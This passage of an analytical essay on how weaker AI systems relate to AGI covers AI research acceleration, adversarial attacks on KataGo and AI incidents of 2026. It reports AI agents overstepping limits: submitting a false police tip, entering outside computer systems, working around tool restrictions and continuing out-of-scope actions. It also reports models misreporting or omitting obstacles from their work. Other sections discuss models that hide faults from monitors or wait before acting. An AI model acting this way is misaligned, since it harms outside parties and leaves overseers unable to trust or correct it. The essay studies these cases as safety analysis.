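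Language models use similar substitutes, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions." Their two examples are using a long context in place of long-term memory and looking up facts that the model misremembers. They regard both as poor replacements for real memory. But the substitutes are improving. Faisal reports that in the winning paper of ARC Prize's 2026 competition, the model had a complete record of what it had seen and done and could search it with code.

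When testers let GPT-6 Astra run code during the ARC-AGI-3 games, it also made its own tools. It wrote a program to find routes through a maze, then others to handle combat and predict where the guards would walk. It checked the predictions against what happened and corrected its understanding of the game. ARC Prize considers such results a measure of the model and its tools together, and people in the human tests had no such tools. But the combined result is the one that matters for judging what the system can do in practice.

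AI systems can produce work that looks right but isn't. One client on the Remote Labor Index wanted a bathroom redesigned, with a realistic picture of the result. GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but its three-dimensional model was a crude, misshapen block. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to assess such work, but it might easily miss this flaw, because seeing it requires opening the design in professional software. The judge ranked models in roughly the right order but accepted nearly three times as much of GPT-5.5's work as human reviewers did. A system that is bad at a task may also be bad at checking it, so using one AI to supervise another won't necessarily expose a weakness they share.

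### The blind spot in Go programs

By 2022, the program KataGo was far stronger than any human at Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) describes how Tony Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. The second program could use KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies, and it eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. But it generally played so badly that human amateurs could beat it.

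To use the trick, a player gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group of the player's own, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo wrongly treats the ring as safe and plays elsewhere until the ring cannot be saved. A human player of moderate strength would see the danger. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

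KataGo had played many millions of games against itself without correcting this mistake. Both sides had the same blind spot, so neither learned to exploit it. Winning nearly every normal game is therefore weak evidence of how a system will do against an opponent who looks for unusual positions. The same method also beat other leading Go programs, which suggests that separate systems trained in similar ways can share a fault.

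Knowing about a fault may not be enough to remove it. KataGo's developers added examples of the ring to its training, and other researchers tried further defences. Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three of these defences in 2024 and found that they gave some protection against the known attacks, but that newly trained opponents could still beat every defended program.

The Go case is only partly reassuring for people who might have to stop a hostile AI. It shows that a superhuman system can have a weakness that ordinary people can exploit. But people found this one with the help of a specially trained program, unlimited practice games and free access to KataGo's network. Someone facing a hostile AI for the first time might have none of these, and might not get a second chance after failing once.

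KataGo's level also depends on whether we measure its average result, which is far above any human's, or its worst, which is below a good amateur's. The average matters for choosing a program to analyse professional games, but the worst case matters for predicting whether KataGo will beat an opponent who has read Wang's paper.

### What a worker needs and what an attacker needs

One missing skill can make an AI unsuitable for a job, because the employer usually decides what the job involves. A few strong skills may still be enough for an attack, since an attacker can choose among many plans and avoid those that need skills the AI lacks.

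Imagine an AI that scores 100 at writing attack software, 60 at persuading people, 30 at long-term planning and 5 at laboratory work. If a job requires all four skills and its quality depends on the weakest, the AI scores 5. Now suppose an attacker is considering three plans:

| Plan | Skills needed | Weakest needed skill |
|---|---|---|
| Trick staff into letting in malicious software | Attack software, persuasion | 60 |
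| Run a long secret campaign against a power grid | Attack software, planning | 30 |
| Make a dangerous virus | Planning, laboratory work | 5 |

An AI's usefulness for an attack is the score of the best available plan, and each plan scores only as high as the weakest skill it needs. Here, the attacker's best plan scores 60. If a human partner supplies excellent planning, the campaign against the power grid rises from 30 to 100. If better defences rule out the first plan and nobody helps with planning, the attacker's best score falls to 30. Weak laboratory skills offer no protection unless every plan depends on them.

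The Remote Labor Index supports the claim about workers. In the first round of tests, 36% of failed projects were incomplete, and 18% had technical problems such as corrupt or empty files. In some projects, a house changed shape from one picture to the next. A client may reject a project for any of these faults, however good the rest is. Dishonest reporting could be just as serious. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. An employer might discover such an omission only after relying on the work.

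But the claim is true only of skills that the job really needs. An AI could lose points in *A Definition of AGI* for failing to repeat rhythms and still be an excellent accountant. Employers can also reorganise the work. If AI does nine-tenths of a job and people do the rest, one person may be able to do the work of ten. The occupation would then survive because people still supply the missing skill, but if demand stays the same, it would need only one in ten of its workers.

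The claim about harm has good evidence for individual skills. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100%, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitGym, a similar test, it succeeded only 42.4% of the time. That rate would often be unacceptable in an employee, but an attacker may need only one success. The model's score of only 46.1 in the robot test would make it a poor warehouse worker but has little bearing on its ability to attack a computer.

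It is much less certain that a few skills are enough for a catastrophe. *A Definition of AGI* lists several dangerous kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, but its descriptions of them are demanding. "Cyberwarfare AI" has to plan and carry out multi-stage attacks on targets such as power grids. "Pandemic AI" has to design and produce a new pathogen, and models that struggle to pick up a dish would need people or specialised laboratory machines for the production. An AI with a single superhuman ability of the kind Sotala calls crucial can therefore do serious harm, but to cause the largest disasters it will often need partners with the abilities it lacks.

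In an accident, unlike an attack, nobody has chosen a plan that avoids the AI's weaknesses. If people let an AI run a hospital's medicine supply, the number of patients it harms may depend on its worst relevant skill. The faults that make it bad at the job would then also make it dangerous if people gave it the job despite them.

Poor long-term memory would matter more in some of these cases than in others. An employee who forgot every conversation overnight would be useless in most offices. Forgetting would hardly matter for an attack that takes an afternoon, because the attack can fit into a model's context. A secret campaign lasting months would need either real memory or very good notes, and notes are still an imperfect substitute. On ARC-AGI-3, the leading models lose between about a sixth and a half of their score when they have to rely on their own notes.

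## Whether systems below human level can speed up AI research

An AI that can't remember its work from one day to the next may still help people build a successor that can. Suppose that, without AI help, it would take ten years of research to turn a weak AGI into one as able as an adult professional. If the weak system doubles the pace of research, the work takes five years. If it makes research ten times as fast, the work takes one year, and people have little time to learn from weak AGI before they have to deal with something stronger.

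Much of the disagreement about the first AGI depends on how much partial systems can speed up AI research. If they speed it up a lot, the weak systems that Christiano expects could quickly lead to the strong ones that Yudkowsky expects, even without a jump at the generality threshold. The case for a long delay would also weaken, because AI could help find the learning methods it lacks. If partial systems help only a little, weak AGI could stay weak for many years. A constant amount of help would shorten the wait without starting the chain reaction that Yudkowsky expects.

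### The work that is left over

Take a project that used to need one unit of time. AI takes over a share p of the work and does it s times as fast, while people do the rest at their old speed. People then need 1 − p units of time and the AI needs p/s, so

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the work that AI does (p) | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast as people | Speed-up if AI takes almost no time |
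|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 100 |

If AI does a fraction p of the research work, it can speed up research by a factor of at most 1/(1 − p), however fast it is. An AI that does half the work instantly only doubles the pace, because people still take as long as before to do the other half. Increasing the AI's share from 90% to 99% raises the limit from 10 to 100, so the last few tasks that AI learns affect the pace far more than the first few.

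Nobody knows p for AI research. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks that researchers at AI companies do, and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. Calculating p from such a list would also require knowing how much time each task took before AI.

The share of code that AI writes is much easier to measure than p, but the two are different. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. If coding used to take up 30% of a researcher's time and AI now does nine-tenths of it instantly, p is only 0.27 and research goes about 1.4 times as fast. In a discussion of Amodei's 2025 forecast about code, Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, partly because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value.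 Anthropic also reported in its filing that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, but that figure counts low-value code too.

The formula also assumes that people go on doing the same tasks, but they tend to reorganise their work when part of it takes much less time. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog therefore considers the share of work done by AI a fairly useless measure. A researcher might, for example, have spent five hours choosing the best of ten ideas and another five programming it. If AI does the programming instantly, the formula gives a speed-up of 2. But the researcher could instead spend half an hour describing all ten ideas to the AI and test every one of them. That would be twenty times as fast, provided there were enough chips to run ten experiments instead of one.

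Checking AI's work reduces the speed-up. If AI does 90% of the work instantly, but people spend a fifth of the time saved on checking its results, the speed-up falls from 10 times to 3.6 times.

### Acceleration at Anthropic

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models. Even if Claude had done that 26% instantly, research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast as without Claude, unless Claude also helped with the rest.

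AI was probably speeding up research at Anthropic a good deal. METR estimates that the company's progress has roughly doubled in pace, based on an eleven-week investigation in which it examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the estimate covers only well-defined tasks and that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI, which on the simplest reading means that AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times what it was. Staff told METR that most of this came from AI assisting people rather than working by itself.

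These estimates are less certain than they sound. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the test scores, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later acceleration.

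AI progress may also have sped up for other reasons. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had sped up since 2023, apparently because of a new kind of model that reasons at length before answering. METR is confident that the recent acceleration at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in computing power. Rodriguez adds that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started that acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted.

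Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster.

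METR's findings are still the best evidence that AI can greatly speed up research without being able to do a researcher's whole job. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The findings surprised people who follow the subject closely. TheZvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

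But they apply to only one company. FutureSearch reports that, according to Google DeepMind, Gemini 4 Argon has not yet reached the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research. Anthropic had likewise said in August that its models were below its early warning threshold, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that they had already crossed it in July.

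### Choosing experiments

Researchers spend much of their time deciding which experiment to run next and what to conclude from the last one. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this skill separately from programming. Its eight research problems cover subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The AI being tested describes an experiment in words, and a programming agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries it out and reports the results. The AI then designs the next experiment. It can use a single H100 chip for up to 40 hours, over at most five days.

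Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same programming agent under the same limits. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the human standard. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score that an AI reached in 20, the AI was twice as efficient.

On this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. GPT-4, released in 2023, was only 0.03 times as efficient as the experts. The efficiency of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has since doubled about every three months.

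The quality of the final results, measured against the experts' results, has doubled about every 15 months throughout, with no such acceleration. Recent models have mainly become much faster at reaching results that an expert could also reach.

The problems are also easier to work on than much real research, because the AI can see a score after each experiment. For four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn made a version that hid the scoring method. On these versions, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With so few problems, the drop could be chance. The comparison is also unfair to the AI, because the experts could see their scores.

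### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents research questions that had no score. The questions came from two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differs from a model's training data. An agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and extra chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a submission to a leading conference.

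The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Nine of the eleven project collaborators who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck in an endless series of errors.

The research itself was poor. On a six-point scale, the reviewers gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after five hours. The other tried six approaches in the first 14 hours, rejected them all on weak evidence, and then argued that no such method could work. That paper's reviewer called this a "proof by example".

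The agents' set-up included an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft and found many of the faults that the human reviewers found later. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. They never started again with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made most of the same mistakes but used up its money in two days.

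Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. But most reviewers would object to poorly chosen data and conclusions that don't follow from the evidence.

Epoch AI tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models, which already knew about the method, did better but did not fully solve the problem. Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities at advanced AI research, so its 2% may understate what the technology can do.

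These failures can be reconciled with the TasteVal results. Opus 4.8, which wrote the two rejected papers, was 0.84 times as efficient as the best experts on TasteVal. It can therefore come close to an expert when it can check each experiment against a score, but do badly when it has to decide for itself what counts as success.

How much this weakness slows AI research depends on what share of the work comes with a score. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know that share at leading companies. If it were 80%, and AI did that part instantly, research could go five times as fast even if AI were useless at the rest.

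### Judgement, novelty and honest reporting

Dishonest reporting does not seem to be the main reason for these failures. Both models in Epoch AI's test overstated their results, but Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents in their study started with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. In five cases, a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent, which had been told to check, caught the error each time. Jaffe and Sherburn found no cheating in the final submissions of the newest models. When models do misreport results, they slow research mainly because people have to spend more time checking.

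In Epoch AI's TasteVal, human experts with 40 hours on a single chip apparently got further than the AI systems by using existing ideas well, rather than by inventing new ones. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' submissions, and none contained a component that was missing from the existing literature. Neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient attempts. The human experts invented nothing either. They combined known methods in 72% of their submissions, tuned one in 20%, and modified one in 8%.

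Kirgis and colleagues' agents started with hypotheses that the original authors found reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But when those hypotheses failed, the agents struggled to design a better test or approach the question differently.

Judgement therefore looks like the most important gap, though the co-authors disagree about whether the problem is poor judgement, a lack of creativity or an inability to abandon an early conclusion. In TasteVal, for example, the best human experts measured how much their results varied by chance and ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation.

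Models are also worse at deciding which research is worth doing. Anthropic's TASTE test uses 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the correct answer for each pair is the proposal that experienced researchers prefer. Anthropic estimates that another human researcher would agree with them 77% of the time. Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

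This ability is improving. In another of the company's experiments, Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

### Replacing judgement with trials

An AI with poor judgement might make up for it by testing far more ideas. Suppose one in five of an expert's ideas works, but only one in fifty of an AI's. The AI needs ten times as many trials to find the same number of good ideas. If each of its trials costs a thirtieth as much, it still finds them for a third of the price.

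The AI also has to recognise which of its ideas are good. Suppose a test passes every idea that works and 5% of those that don't. If the AI tests 1,000 ideas and 20 of them work, those 20 will pass, along with 49 that don't work, so fewer than a third of the ideas that pass actually work. For the expert, 200 ideas that work and 40 that don't would pass, so five-sixths of the ideas that pass would work.

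A second test solves most of this problem. If the AI retests its 69 apparent successes and chance affects each test independently, about 22 pass, of which 20 are real. This takes only 7% more trials and requires no insight, so developers could build it into the software that runs the experiments. Some of what human researchers do by judgement can become routine in this way.

But more trials won't help an AI that is asking the wrong question or using unsuitable data. The agents studied by Kirgis and colleagues had already run hundreds of experiments and had money for many more. To fix this kind of mistake, they needed to act on the criticism they were getting.

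### Computing power for experiments

A shortage of chips may also limit cheap trials. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a trend towards AI that designs its own successor, but only "given enough compute". At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume, 40 hours on one H100 costs $100, so a thousand trials cost $100,000. If an idea needed testing on 10,000 chips for 40 hours, each trial would cost $1 million and a thousand would cost $1 billion. Researchers can try ideas on small models first, but the results may not hold for large ones.

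Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats the limit on computing power as evidence that AI is already helping researchers enormously. Cotra starts from METR's finding that the rate of progress has doubled. A model's ability depends on the computing used to train it and on how efficiently its algorithms use that computing. If each had contributed half of earlier progress and computing grew no faster than before, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate, since (1 + 3)/2 = 2. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

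Better algorithms in turn require both research labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important, so that

progress in algorithms ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays the same, tripling this progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times to allow for the easier discoveries running out. That would be like every researcher doing ten days' work each day, which would help far more than hiring ten times as many people.

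Cotra notes that this result is close to informal polls of Anthropic's staff, who report being about 12 times as productive with the best internal model. But METR considers those polls very weak evidence, so the agreement adds little support. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labour. If it rose with labour to the power 0.3 instead of 0.5, tripling progress would take about 39 times as much labour, rather than 9 times.

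In Cotra's formula, extra labour always brings more progress, though with diminishing returns, whereas the bottleneck formula limits how much labour can speed up research. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to finish, even unlimited labour can only double the pace.

AI can raise that ceiling by getting more out of each experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while it waited for results, it became 1.38 times as efficient for 53% more money, though the difference could be due to chance. Models are also getting better at predicting results, which lets them skip some experiments. On TasteVal data, they have closed about half the gap between a simple guess and the most accurate prediction possible.

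METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new algorithms would stop further gains at Anthropic within a year. But Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in this because its view of the obstacles changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of these obstacles.

Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's recent trend into two mathematical models of research feedback. The first comes from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. In it, AI's growing skill at research can make each doubling of its contribution come sooner than the last. With Kokotajlo's assumptions, this skill is enough to cause this acceleration in 51% of simulations. With TasteVal's trend, the figure rises to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that AI improves equally fast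 at choosing which problems to work on, a skill TasteVal does not measure.

The second model, by the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues, is less favourable to a runaway process. It measures ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. For progress in algorithms to sustain itself, each extra point on the index has to make research effort about 17% more effective. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9%, based on gains that companies have reported.

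That estimate leaves out the benefit of choosing experiments better. At TasteVal's recent rate, each extra point makes computing power for experiments about 16% more effective. When Jaffe and Sherburn add this to the model, progress sustains itself under most of the assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider reasonable, but only if AI directs all the experiments and no research money goes to people. If a third of the spending goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments take up more than about 30% of the budget. AI that still needs human judgement could therefore make research much faster for years without making progress self-sustaining.

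## Harm from weak systems and whether it serves as a warning

If weak AI helps people build strong AI sooner, they have less time to learn from weak systems' mistakes. How much they learn depends on whether those systems do enough harm for people to notice, and on how people respond.

### The flash crash of 2010

The programs behind the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010 were far simpler than any language model. In their official report, the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulate America's stock and futures markets, trace the crash largely to one big sale on a day when bad news from Europe had already pushed prices down.

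At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, this was the largest one-day change in any trader's net position in that contract so far that year. The program was set to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. It finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of that size, which the company made partly by hand and partly with programs that considered the price, had taken more than five hours.

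The selling program treated heavy trading as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. But high-speed trading programs had begun passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more than before. This activity made the selling program sell faster. Many other automated systems stopped trading because of the strange price movements, which left some shares with almost no buyers. Some shares sold for a cent or less, and others for $100,000.

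Share indices fell a further 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Futures prices began to rise again after the exchange's computers halted trading in the contract for five seconds. By 3 p.m. most shares were close to their earlier prices, and the market closed about 3% down. According to the official report, over 98% of the shares sold during the crisis traded within 10% of their earlier price.

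The selling program needed no intelligence to do this, because its owner had given it $4.1 billion worth of contracts to sell, but it did need the right circumstances. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by one of the futures commissioners, finds no single culprit. Investors were nervous, buyers were scarce, and traders who profit from price differences spread the disruption to other markets within minutes.

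### The incidents of 2026

The AI models that caused trouble in 2026 were much more capable than those trading programs, but some of what they did required very little skill. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes Claude models submitting sensitive forms on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, exploiting a basic software flaw on a server, and getting around restrictions on data and tools. Anthropic says most of these cases involved "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle when it can't finish a task as given.

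The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to remember someone who matched the description. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that the page did not describe any suspect. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit filling in forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample text rather than trying to deceive anyone.

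The police website marked the AI model's false tip as spam, and no detective saw it. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, after 72 days, and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay unacceptable.

In more serious cases, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organisations' computer systems without permission during tests. Both companies disclosed these cases in July (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's models had internet access because of a mistake in the set-up of their test environment, not because they had broken out of it. Anthropic found three such incidents by searching about 141,000 records of its models' work. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, which dated from January but came to light only in August. Anthropic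 then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

A seven-month delay matters when models improve quickly. If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, as METR has estimated, it roughly triples in seven months, so a developer may be running a much stronger model by the time it learns what an earlier one did.

Only four incidents were found in 481 million records, but most of those records came from work in which the model had no opportunity to do anything similar. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the true rate for that exercise could easily be from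 11% to 35%. Even a rate of 11% suggests that the four incidents were rare mainly because the model seldom had the opportunity to cause one.

### How far these cases are from catastrophe

In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) rank cases of lost control over AI by severity (how many people are affected and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop). They distinguish three degrees, but stress that the boundaries are not exact.

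| Degree | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain | The false police tip |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering, hard but possible to contain | An engineered epidemic that vaccines eventually stop |
| Strict loss of control | The greatest possible harm, and permanent | Human extinction |

The false tip clearly belongs in the lowest group, deviation, and so do the summer's break-ins, as far as anyone knows, though the examples are not theirs. An event counts as more than a deviation only if it is hard to stop and does enough damage to meet the US government's threshold for national emergencies. Even a disaster that killed ten million people, the minimum for a catastrophe under Sotala's definition, would be only a bounded loss of control.

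The flash crash shows why the scale needs both measures, although it did not involve AI in the modern sense. For a few minutes, the fall in share prices was worth hundreds of billions of dollars on paper, which would have been a very severe loss if it had lasted. Prices recovered because an automatic pause gave buyers time to return. The trading programs had no reason to resist the pause and no means of doing so.

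Harm can therefore be large and sudden without much intelligence, but making it last usually takes more intelligence, because the AI has to keep people from switching it off or repairing the damage. Some harms, however, persist without further effort from whoever started them. A virus keeps spreading, and nobody can call back a nuclear missile. A weak system is most likely to cause a catastrophe if it has access to something like these, or if it helps people who do.

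### Why METR judged the risk to be low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report. Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent most catastrophic harm.

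METR's reviewers agreed with the rating but gave less credit to the safeguards. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, judged the risk low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would expect. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing.

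If the risk is low because models have limited capability, it will rise as they improve unless something else keeps it down. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is badly misaligned, a 1% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and a 30% chance that the safeguards would fail. The overall risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.03%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the risk rises to 1.5%. To bring it back down to 0.03%, developers would have to make misalignment or safeguard failure fifty times less likely, and the later model might also be better at evading safeguards.

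Better behaviour may not compensate for the greater danger when a more capable model fails. In April, TheZvi's *Claude Mythos* described the model of that name as the best behaved so far but also the one whose failures would be most dangerous. People give a more capable model more important work and watch it less closely.

Risk could also rise suddenly. Anthropic lists as a limitation that relevant abilities may change abruptly as models get bigger. A developer that relies on its models being weak therefore needs to know when they no longer are, and METR doubts that Anthropic's methods would show this.

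### Whether weak systems will give a warning

Some researchers find the many small failures reassuring. titotal expects AI to become able to attack people long before it can defeat them. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he argues that developers can fail many times and learn from it, because new models are expensive, improve fairly slowly during training, and have never been far ahead of the previous ones. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, expects safeguards to develop step by step along with the models.

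Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, adds that the dangers of new technologies usually appear quickly. People died in cars, trains and aeroplanes almost as soon as these came into use. He compares the worst AI incidents to crash tests on cars without seatbelts or airbags, because developers had switched off the models' normal safeguards. Unlike crash tests, though, the AI tests affected outside organisations. Some dangers also take a long time to appear. Manufacturers sold CFCs for refrigerators from the 1930s, but chemists didn't work out until 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer.

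For a failure to work as a warning, people have to notice it, understand it and act on it. If each of these is 70% likely, a single failure leads to useful action about 34% of the time. With five independent failures, the chance that at least one leads to useful action is about 88%. That is why it could help for many weak systems to fail first, but the failures may not be independent. If a company ignores the first one because fixing the cause would be expensive, it will probably ignore the next four for the same reason.

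*Catastrophe through Chaos*, by a member of the AI safety group Apollo Research, explains how reasonable people could ignore a long series of warnings. In its scenario, AI agents regularly make mistakes and sometimes try to turn off their own safeguards. A few of the accidents kill people. Each time, developers decide that the benefits outweigh the harm and keep using the system, as people do with cars. They are right about that system, but they leave out its more capable successor, which the accidents should have made them worry about.

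Kendiukhov thinks institutions may play down even deaths caused by AI. One of his real examples of carelessness is a bug at OpenAI that reversed a model's training signal, so the model learned to produce the sexually explicit text it was supposed to avoid. The staff were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. A commenter hopes a near miss with severe damage will make organisations more careful.

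Developers may also fix only the failures they can see. Suppose a model has 100 faults and monitoring detects 80 of them. If training removes all 80, 20 faults remain. If training removes only 60 and teaches the model to hide the other 20, 40 remain. Monitoring then detects no faults in either case, so the developer can't tell the two outcomes apart by counting incidents.

The most worrying possibility is that a capable system would see the advantage of waiting and so give no warning. Yudkowsky's example was an AI that does nothing suspicious until it can hide everything. The models of 2026 did not behave like this. *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), an article by the economist Daron Acemoglu in The Korea Times, reports that OpenAI's agents acknowledged in writing that their actions were outside the intended scope but continued, partly because other agents were doing the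 same thing.

Some further evidence suggests that today's models are not biding their time. A model that was doing so should behave better in tests than in real use, but OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. However, this result concerns ordinary warnings, and a model might treat a real chance of taking power differently. Even if today's models are not waiting, that is weak evidence about later ones, because waiting requires long-term planning, which today's models still do poorly.

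### What companies and governments did

The incidents of 2026 led to precautions within weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new program that detects when a model is trying to escape a test environment or has unexpectedly reached the internet, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. After the October cases, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations and began changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. The UK AI Security Institute stopped enabling internet access by default in its hacking tests.

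These measures address only the specific failures that prompted them. Companies and governments found it harder to agree on what the failures meant. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfigured test rather than misaligned goals, but it later retreated from that claim. When the campaigner Nathan Calvin criticised the letter, Amodei accepted that the company could have handled it better, according to TheZvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

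Acemoglu instead thinks the incidents show that companies are training models badly, by rewarding them for scores that encourage cheating. He sees no compelling evidence that well-trained and well-monitored models would escape control, and he recommends simpler measures of success and AI for narrower purposes. His diagnosis may well be right, but if companies keep training models in the same way, those models can do more damage as they become more capable.

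The political response was weaker than the technical one. In September, President Trump had the heads of the leading AI companies sign an agreement to police themselves. He called it "morally binding", which suggests that no court could enforce it. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI over its July incident, and OpenAI says the case has no merit.

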